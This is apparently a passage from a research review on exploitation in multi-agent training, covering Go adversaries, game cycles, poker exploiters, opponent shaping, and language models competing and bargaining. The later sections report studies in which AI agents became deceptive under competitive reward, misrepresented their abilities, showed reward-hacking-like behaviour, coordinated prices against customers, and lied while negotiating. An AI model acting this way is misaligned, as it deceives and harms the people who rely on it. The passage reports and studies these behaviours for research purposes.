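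|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 52% | 68% | 34 / 34 / 32 |
| 72% | 69% | 82% | 41 / 41 / 18 |
| 56% | 89% | 94% | 47 / 47 / 6 |
| Below 50% | Never spreads | Never outscores them | 100 / 0 / 0 |

Partly fixing the engine's weakness delays the exploiters' spread but increases their share of the balanced mix. Amateurs limit the number of exploiters, and when exploiters beat engines less often, more engines remain to beat the amateurs. Exploiters disappear for good only if the fix brings their win rate against the engine below 50%.

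### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues give a general way to separate the part of a game that rewards overall strength from the part that goes round in circles. They describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which can be agent v's probability of beating agent w, minus ½. A positive value means that v usually wins. They prove that any such function is the sum of two parts:

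φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The *transitive* part, in square brackets, is a difference between two skill ratings. The *cyclic* part, c, averages to zero for every agent, so an agent that gains from it against some opponents must lose as much against others.

The proof also shows how to calculate an agent's rating, f, which is its average φ against the whole population. c is the part of φ that the ratings don't explain. The split between f and c therefore depends on how common each type of agent is. The ratings in the Go example are as follows.

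| Population (engines / exploiters / amateurs) | Engine's rating | Exploiter's rating | Amateur's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 1 / 9 | +0.04 | +0.38 | −0.45 |
| 34 / 34 / 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 / 10 / 80 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |

The exploiter is the most skilled player in the first population and the least skilled in the last, although every player plays the same way in both. In the balanced population, all ratings are zero and the game is entirely cyclic. "Skill" here means doing well against the opponents in the current population, so a tournament that selects for it can select an exploiter.

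Missing opponents cause a similar problem. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. In a population of engines and amateurs, the amateurs look useless, and a designer might reasonably discard them. Their value becomes clear only when the population gains an exploiter that beats the engines but loses to the amateurs.

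Balduzzi and colleagues also designed a training method that encourages agents to specialise. It finds a Nash equilibrium of the current population, then trains each agent in that equilibrium only against the agents it already beats or ties with. This is meant to make agents build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses. They tested the method on two games about dividing limited resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads ten coins over three areas, wins an area by putting more coins there, and wins the game by taking the most areas. The method produced stronger populations than self-play or two other versions of PSRO did.

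The method could also fail if every agent has a narrow flaw that no other agent shares, because it can then go on finding separate exploits and produce a large collection of specialists. The Go attacks are evidence that this could happen in practice, since the original adversary's sequences worked much less well on other engines.

The opposite approach is to train each agent against opponents that beat it, as AlphaStar's main agents mostly do. Balduzzi and colleagues considered this in a simple game where every agent is a point in a disc. Agents near the edge win and lose decisively, while an agent at the centre ties with everyone. Training agents against opponents that beat them pulled the population towards the centre. The researchers saw this as a drawback because it made the population less varied. But the centre is also the game's equilibrium, so this would suit a designer who wants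 one agent that is hard to exploit.

### Do cycles disappear as players get better?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles mostly die out among strong players, which would make exploiters less of a concern. They picture a game as a spinning top, whose height represents strength and whose width represents the amount of cycling among players of similar strength. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone, wide in the middle because many styles counter one another, and narrower again towards perfect play.

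"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the spinning top, where strategies beat each other in cycles, can be enormously wide. In Go, each player could use their opening moves on one half of the board to encode an identity number. A prearranged list would give the winner for each pair of numbers, and the other player would deliberately lose. The list can contain any pattern of results, including one long cycle, so Go has cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Sensible players don't play this way, and the proof leaves open whether strong players have few cycles.

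The evidence for a narrow top comes from experiments. For each of several board games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying the search depth and random choices of standard search programs. They included some programs that tried to lose. They then sorted the players by a method called *Nash clustering*:

1. Play every player against every other and find a Nash equilibrium of the results.
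2. Put all the players that the equilibrium uses into the top group.
3. Remove them and repeat with the players that remain.

A large group means that many players of similar strength counter one another. In the real games tested, the groups were largest at intermediate strength and smaller towards the weakest and strongest play. However, the version of Go tested used a board of only 3 by 3 points.

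"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also tested how this shape affects training, using a simple procedure that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with a player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a certain size reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. This supports the use of leagues, which keep many different opponents. It also suggests that agents that start out strong, for example by imitating people, need less variety because they start higher up the spinning top.

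Wang and colleagues present their Go result as a challenge to this view. KataGo is stronger than any human, so it should be near the top, where cycles should be rare. Yet it loses to a novice-level program that ordinary amateurs can beat, and KataGo beats those amateurs.

KataGo is still far from perfect, so the spinning top may yet narrow at higher levels of play. A player that never makes a mistake can't belong to a cycle, because nobody beats it on average. But the idea is then much less useful to developers, because it doesn't specify how strong an agent has to be before cycles stop mattering, and in Go, being much better than every human was not enough.

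They could also say that the adversary is too weak to count, since the idea concerns players of similar strength. But Nash clustering would put the engine, the exploiter and the amateur in the same group, because the equilibrium of their results includes all three. How narrow the top looks therefore depends on whether the sample includes an exploiter. The board-game samples probably didn't include one, because they consisted of general-purpose search programs, none trained to beat a particular opponent.

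Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a weak, highly exploitable strategy that does so, and they cite AlphaStar's exploiters as an example. They think cycles among strategies may therefore cause more trouble for training algorithms than for human players.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), StarCraft was the game whose players came from a real training run, AlphaStar's league. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reanalysed these results and found a strong correlation between a player's strength and the number of cycles it belonged to, which did not appear in games such as Hex. The spinning top model would not normally predict this correlation, because cycles should become more common with strength and then rarer again.

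The league's exploiters may explain the difference, since nearly all of its cycles included at least one of them. Most likely, cycles become rare among agents trained for general strength, but deliberately training an exploiter can often create a new cycle.

### Games won or opponents beaten

Even with a fixed set of opponents, the winner can depend on how a tournament counts wins. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The training methods differed in which teachers the agents first imitated and which opponents they then faced. Fifty agents played a round robin with 500 games per pair, and the top 20 then played each other again with 2,000 games per pair.

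The table shows results for two of these agents. The specialist won some matches by a wide margin and lost others, while the generalist beat nearly every opponent, often narrowly. An agent "beat" an opponent if it won more than half of their games.

| Tournament and measure | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, games won | 58.5% (1st) | 57.0% (2nd) |
| 50 agents, opponents beaten | 38 of 49 (8th) | 47 of 49 (1st) |
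| 20 agents, games won | 53.9% (2nd) | 54.5% (1st) |
| 20 agents, opponents beaten | 8 of 19 (9th) | 19 of 19 (1st) |

In the larger tournament, the specialist won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. Its high win rates against some opponents made up for its losses to others when agents were compared by games won, but not when they were compared by opponents beaten. Leaving out the 30 lowest-rated agents was enough to remove the specialist's advantage, and the generalist came first on both measures in the resulting smaller tournament.

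No single ranking could have matched all the results. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all possible groups of three formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss had decided every match. Many of the matches were close, so some of these cycles are probably due to chance. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than chance could easily explain.

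Neither agent is strictly an exploiter, because both trained to beat a wide range of opponents, but the choice of measure would matter for a real exploiter too. Suppose the players in the Go example multiplied according to how many opponents they beat in a long match, instead of how many games they won. An exploiter that won 56% of its games against the engine would then do as well as one that won 97%, so the partial fixes in the earlier table would have no effect. Either exploiter would spread once engines made up half its opponents, and would outscore the engine once they made up two-thirds.

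Ananda Kumar also compared two training methods that differed in only one setting, which made agents play more of their games against fixed outside opponents, such as a rule-based program, and fewer against their own past versions. Agents trained with this setting did best against all four outside opponents in the final tests. Two language models won 7.3% of their games against these agents and 14.8% against agents trained without the setting. But in the tournament of 20, the agents trained with the setting finished 16th, 17th and 20th.

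Two of those outside opponents, a random player and the rule-based program, had also been available in training, but the language models had not. Each method used only one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, keeping only the league's winners would have discarded the agents that did best against outsiders, which suggests that success within a league can be a poor guide to success outside it.

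### Making money from weak players

The Go exploiter needs opponents that are strong but flawed, whereas a poker agent can profit from opponents that are simply weak. An equilibrium player mostly misses these profits because it does not adapt to its opponents' mistakes.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to exploit weaknesses in its opponents' play. The agent adjusts its play using a record of its earlier hands against the same opponent, including bets and revealed cards. It trained against strong versions of itself, a collection of older versions, and deliberately weak players, such as one that almost always raised and another that almost always folded.

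In Leduc poker, a miniature game with a six-card deck, they tested it against the eight weak players from training and twelve new ones. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The top row shows the most that anyone could win from each opponent, averaged across opponents.

| Player | Against familiar weak players | Against new weak players |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |
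| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without its record of past hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium player | 0.41 | 0.53 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium player in both tests. About half of its winnings depended on the record of past hands. It achieved 72% of the best possible result against familiar opponents and 60% against new ones, so it had probably learned to recognise general styles of bad play, not just the eight players from training.

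AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, whereas the Go adversary loses badly to any opponent without the flaw it exploits. Selection could favour an agent like AlphaExploitem in quite ordinary populations. Suppose it lost 0.05 big blinds per hand to equilibrium players, a made-up figure, and won 0.69 more per hand than they do against weak players. It would outperform the equilibrium players once weak players made up about 7% of its opponents. If the weak players then went broke and left, it would lose that advantage.

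The test against an equilibrium player is weak evidence of how exploitable AlphaExploitem is, because equilibrium players often fail to punish mistakes, which is also why they earn less from weak opponents. Murgoci and colleagues did not report training a best response against it. Someone could try to fool it by playing badly for a few hands and then changing style, but nearly all the weak players in the tests kept to one style. The results also come from very small games, and full-sized poker offers many more ways to play badly.

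### Do more opponents produce generalists?

If narrow exploiters do well because they face few kinds of opponent, adding more opponents should favour generalists. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Digital Red Queen* with Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called *warriors* fight inside a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to be the last one running by making the others crash, for instance by overwriting their code. A language model wrote the warriors and suggested changes to them, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the ones that fought best.

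The first experiment evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of the human-written ones, counting each that at least one of them could beat or tie. On average, a single evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9%. Selection against one fixed opponent had produced mostly specialists, much as it did in Go.

They then ran the process in rounds, repeating it from 96 different starting warriors. In each round, a new warrior had to do well against the winners of earlier rounds, and it then joined them. To measure how well the winners generalised, they counted how many of 317 human-written warriors each winner could beat or tie with. None of the 317 had been an opponent in later rounds. The share rose over the rounds, and one particularly good warrior reached 84.5%.

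In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, warriors became more general even when each new one faced only the winner of the previous round. A growing set of opponents was therefore not necessary, and the results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a growing history of opponents produces more robust warriors. The opponents did keep changing in every version of the experiment. Each round also started from the earlier winners, so later warriors had benefited from a longer search, which may explain some of the improvement.

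Warriors that faced as many as ten earlier winners formed 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than warriors that faced only the latest winner. The older opponents seem to have reduced cycling, even though they were not needed for general improvement.

Balduzzi and colleagues' split of games into transitive and cyclic parts suggests why both could be true. In a purely transitive game, the choice of opponent doesn't affect which strategy is best, so training against any opponent leads to general strength. Core War probably has a large transitive part and a smaller cyclic one. If so, a warrior that beats the last winner is usually better overall, but may still lose to an older winner. In a mostly cyclic game like rock-paper-scissors, training against only the latest winner would bring no general improvement.

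### Reward, selection and selfishness

Training agents to win does not necessarily make them selfish. What training rewards, which agents survive selection, and whether an agent benefits itself at others' expense are three separate questions.

AlphaStar's main agents and exploiters get the same reward for winning. But the designers reset the main exploiters, train the main agents against frozen copies of those exploiters, and keep only a main agent for final use. An exploiter that does well therefore improves the agents it was rewarded for defeating, which nobody could predict from its reward alone.

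Different rules for keeping agents can also produce very different populations from similar rewards. AlphaStar's league keeps every frozen copy, even one that loses to almost everybody. Murgoci and colleagues' main league has only a few places, and a new version gets in only if it is rated higher than the lowest-rated member. An exploiter that beat the best agent but lost to the rest would probably not qualify. The researchers also keep separate collections of older versions and weak players, which partly make up for this by supplying other opponents.

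Kumar and colleagues grouped warriors by how much memory they used and how many processes they started in total during a battle, then kept the best warrior in each group. A mediocre warrior could therefore survive if it was unusual enough. When they kept only the best warrior overall, the search produced worse results, especially in later rounds. Keeping agents that are not currently the best can therefore help produce better ones, but only if a separate, later step selects the good ones.

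An exploiter's victims may gain nothing unless a designer discards the exploiters and trains the main agent on its defeats. In the Go population, engines that lose become rarer. If the exploiters take over, the standard of play collapses, but the average win rate stays at 50%, so results within the population don't reveal the collapse. The real KataGo benefited from its defeats only because its developer later trained it on them.

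These results don't show whether the agents are selfish. In a two-player zero-sum game, a main agent, an exploiter and an equilibrium player all win at their opponent's expense. The Go adversary need not want to harm KataGo either, since its training only increases the probability of moves that led to wins. Selfish behaviour is easier to identify in games where an agent could also do well by helping others, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game.

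## Do agents trained to win exploit others when the game is not zero-sum?

Agents trained only for their own reward sometimes learn to exploit others in games where both sides could gain. The same kind of training can also produce cooperation, and the outcome depends much on how the other player learns and responds.

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploiting the opponent is the task. In a *general-sum* game, the players' rewards don't have to cancel out, so an agent can do well by cooperating, exploiting its partner, or mixing the two. Exploitation can also lower the agent's own reward if the partner stops cooperating.

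### Learning to steer another learner

The standard test is the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first agent's points, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so in a single round both agents should defect and get −2 each. When the game repeats, they can do better with *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each get −1 per round.

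Ordinary learning agents rarely learn to cooperate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) paired two "naive" learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each treating the other as a fixed part of the environment. Both learned to defect, and their average payoff was −1.98. The researchers then introduced LOLA, a method that takes the partner's learning into account.

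Let V¹(θ¹, θ²) be the first agent's expected reward, where θ¹ and θ² are the parameters of the two agents' policies. A naive learner adjusts θ¹ to raise this value as if θ² will stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²),

where Δθ² is the learning step it expects its partner to take next. That step depends on θ¹, because the partner learns from their games together. If the first agent always defects, the partner learns to defect too. If the first agent repays cooperation with cooperation, the partner learns to cooperate, which raises the first agent's own reward.

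Foerster and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own points, with no bonus for cooperation or exploitation. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54, which was still better than the naive learner would have done against another naive learner.

LOLA accounts for only one step of its partner's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which trains agents to plan over much more of that learning. It treats a series of 100 games as one long game. The partner learns after each game, while the M-FOS agent chooses its next policy based on both players' current policies. Its reward is the total from all 100 games.

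| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |

M-FOS extorted the naive learner. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating fairly often, then alternated between defecting and a policy that made cooperation just worthwhile for the learner. The naive learner ended up scoring less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting, so it lost points by learning. The pair's combined score was still much better than that of two naive learners, but M-FOS's own gain was larger than the combined gain.

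M-FOS also extorted a more capable partner, which always played the best response to M-FOS's next policy. Against this partner, it learned a strategy close to one that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The extorter cooperates just enough that the partner's best reply is to keep cooperating, even though the extorter gets most of the benefit.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other, although they had the same selfish reward as before. They trained first against naive learners and then gradually against each other, because the outcome of plain self-play in such games depends heavily on the agents' starting policies. The choice of learning algorithm could matter just as much. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against LOLA with two algorithms and put the better result for M-FOS in their main table. With the same selfish reward and the same partner, M-FOS learned the extortion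 shown above under one algorithm, while under the other the two agents cooperated almost perfectly and got −1.03 and −1.02.

Attempts to extort can also hurt both agents. In the game of Chicken, two agents drive towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 point and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA agents learned to go straight, which earned them an average of 0.94 points against naive learners but −85.96 against each other. *COLA* (2022) traces this failure to how LOLA treats an agent's partner, as a naive learner that will adapt to the agent, without accounting for a partner that is trying the same thing.

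### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents learned to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma without a built-in theory of how their partner learns. The agents could remember all the earlier rounds and adapt as they played. Each agent spent half its training games with another learning agent and half with simple strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of partner it had.

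The researchers took the process apart to see why it worked:

1. An agent trained only on the random strategies learned to recognise its partner's strategy and adapt to it within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen one adapted to unfair treatment by cooperating.
3. They then trained two such extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both gradually became cooperative.

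When the researchers removed the random strategies, or told the agents who their partner was, the agents fell back to mutual defection. Variety among training partners helped here, as it does in a league, but in this case it led to cooperation. Like KataGo, the frozen agent in the second step was a victim that could not learn to resist its opponent, so the new agent had no reason to stop extorting it.

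*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapted the idea behind M-FOS to agents built on language models and found similar behaviour. The agents were again maximising their own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, they steered other learners towards outcomes that favoured the agents doing the steering. In games that reward coordination, and in a modified prisoner's dilemma, they steered their partners towards outcomes that were good for both.

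### Finding a partner's weaknesses without sabotage

In a fully cooperative game, the players all get the same reward, as OpenAI Five's heroes do at a team spirit of 1. The usual kind of adversarial policy, which is rewarded when the victim fails, makes little sense here. It can make the victim fail by not doing its share of the work. No victim could do well with such a partner, so the failure doesn't reveal any flaws in the victim.

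Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, ruled out this kind of sabotage by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, who need not be the victim. In a two-player zero-sum game this condition changes nothing, because a successful adversary is already a best response to its victim.

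To enforce the condition, the researchers add a third agent, the *manipulator*:

1. The adversary plays mainly with the manipulator and learns to earn as much shared reward as possible.
2. The manipulator predicts how the adversary's policy will change as it learns, much as LOLA does. It adjusts its own play so that the adversary will learn habits that work badly with the victim.
3. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the victim.

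The adversary also plays a few training games with the victim and tries to do well in them. Without these games, the manipulator could succeed just by leaving the adversary unprepared for situations that arise when playing with the victim.

Lauffer and colleagues tried this on *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together for finished dishes. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The victim had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around each other. The adversary went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. This is a real weakness, since a sensible human partner might easily go anticlockwise too.

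The design rewarded the manipulator when the victim failed, so it directly rewarded searching for weaknesses. But the adversary gained nothing from this. It shared the score of 4.6 and would have done better by its own objective with a partner who moved the other way.

The attack did not always work. In another game, two agents had to collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other. A plain adversary lowered every victim's score to 0 by collecting nothing. The new adversary only lowered the score of a victim trained by self-play from 0.98 to 0.96. A variant of the attack looked for partners with whom another agent did well and the victim did badly, and it lowered the same victim's score to 0.16.

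### Language models competing for an audience

Companies compete for customers and politicians compete for votes, and both can train language models to help them win. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with three tasks: writing sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for election candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. The contest between two sellers or candidates is close to zero-sum, but a deceptive message mostly harms the audience, who aren't competing.

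They trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message the majority chose. In the other, *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

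A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. Gains are in percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
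| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose by two or three percentage points. El and Zou had rewarded only the audience's approval, so the extra deception was a side effect.

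The relative increases sound much bigger than the absolute ones. For Llama's sales pitches, a 14% rise in misrepresentation means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou's abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Its social-media figures, a 7.5% gain and 188.6% more disinformation, do come from the same model and method.

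It is also unclear how much the deception helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the extra deception, rather than selection for approval.

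The simulated audience is another limitation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. The models again became more successful. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Only the increases in misrepresentation and populism therefore look fairly robust.

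Real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. But they only compared descriptions. A customer who received a watch case made of the wrong material could return it and leave a bad review, so a model that learned from such customers might have less to gain from lying.

### Does competition make models more deceptive?

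Studies in 2026 tested for the same effect in different settings, with mixed results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against one another for contracts, were rewarded for winning, and rewrote their own instructions as they gained experience. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

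More lying did not always help, however. GPT-5's bids were more deceptive when the instructions explicitly allowed deception, but it did not win more often. One group of strong models won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. Moderate deception seems to have worked better than constant deception, perhaps because frequent false claims are easier to spot.

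*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* reports behaviour resembling *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects a reward without doing the intended task. This happened even though the agents had no stated reward, did not know how payment worked and got no feedback. The paper also describes work by Tian (2026), in which two sellers coordinated their prices with help from a language model that advised both of them on strategy. Cooperation between agents can thus harm a third party, in this case the customers.

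*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a mostly negative result. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in the models' behavior, though this is a short run and longer training might have had an effect. Fine-tuning on examples graded for successful deception did not clearly make the models lie more often, although their lies became more effective in some conversations.

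### Bargaining for profit

Bargaining is a more direct test, because an agent can profit at the expense of the agent it is talking to. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1 difference is the *surplus* they divide. Each extra cent for the seller is a cent less for the buyer, but if they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

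In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bargained like this for up to six rounds, sending messages with their offers. In some games, one side knew the other's limit, while the other knew only a range for its opponent's. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side should capture most of the surplus.

The opposite happened with all five untrained models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, for example, a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit got 70% of the surplus. The informed side often made misleading claims but didn't profit from them. The uninformed side opened with tougher offers, conceded less and ended up ahead.

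Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, where agents negotiated over several issues at once. The agents could work out what the other side valued, but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. The opening offers mattered more. Telling the agents to ask for something in return for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

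Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning against an untrained copy, rewarding it only for its own profit. A trained buyer pushed the price down by about 45% of the surplus. Trained sellers pushed it up by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm. In the 47% case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. Another language model rated the agents' honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and training lowered the rating by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. Lying itself was never rewarded, so both the exploitation and the dishonesty emerged from the reward for profit.

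When it could not send messages, a trained buyer lost almost all its price advantage. A trained seller kept its advantage but closed only 2.5% of deals, compared with 63% when it could send them.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to negotiate against itself as both buyer and seller. The trained sellers still took more than half the surplus, and the agents closed fewer deals, which cut the total benefit by up to 14% of the available surplus. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two agents that could steer each other ended up cooperating. One likely reason for the difference is that each negotiation was separate, so a buyer who got a bad deal could not punish the seller in the next one, and tit-for-tat depends on that threat.

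These training results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The untrained buyer is also very easy to exploit because it will pay more than its own limit, which a stronger model would probably refuse to do.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when a stronger model bargains with a weaker one over real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the market's four runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

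For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People hardly noticed the difference and rated deals made by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run.

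The agents worked from written instructions, with no extra training for the market. Telling them to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. The stronger agents' advantage seems to have come from general ability. Getting a better price is at most a mild form of exploitation, since both sides agreed to the trade, but over many purchases it could cost people with weaker agents quite a lot.

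Other studies suggest that a stronger model doesn't always bargain better. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its success in negotiation, although larger models did better within Google's Gemini series. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The best bargainers did about equally well with cheap and expensive goods. Weaker ones did better only with expensive goods, where a bigger gap between the two sides' limits left more room for mistakes.

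Language models may also be easy for simpler negotiating programs to exploit. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models in a market with scarce goods. Against the two strongest conventional negotiating programs they faced, the models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) made exploitation the task. One agent was given $100 and told to keep as much as possible, while another tried to talk it into handing money over. All 15 agents played both roles against one another. After the researchers removed the agents most likely to distort the comparison, the identity of the agent holding the money explained 22% of the variation in the amount transferred, compared with only 4% for the identity of the agent asking for it. Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) had earlier studied the same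 game and found that every model they tested was better at resisting than at persuading.
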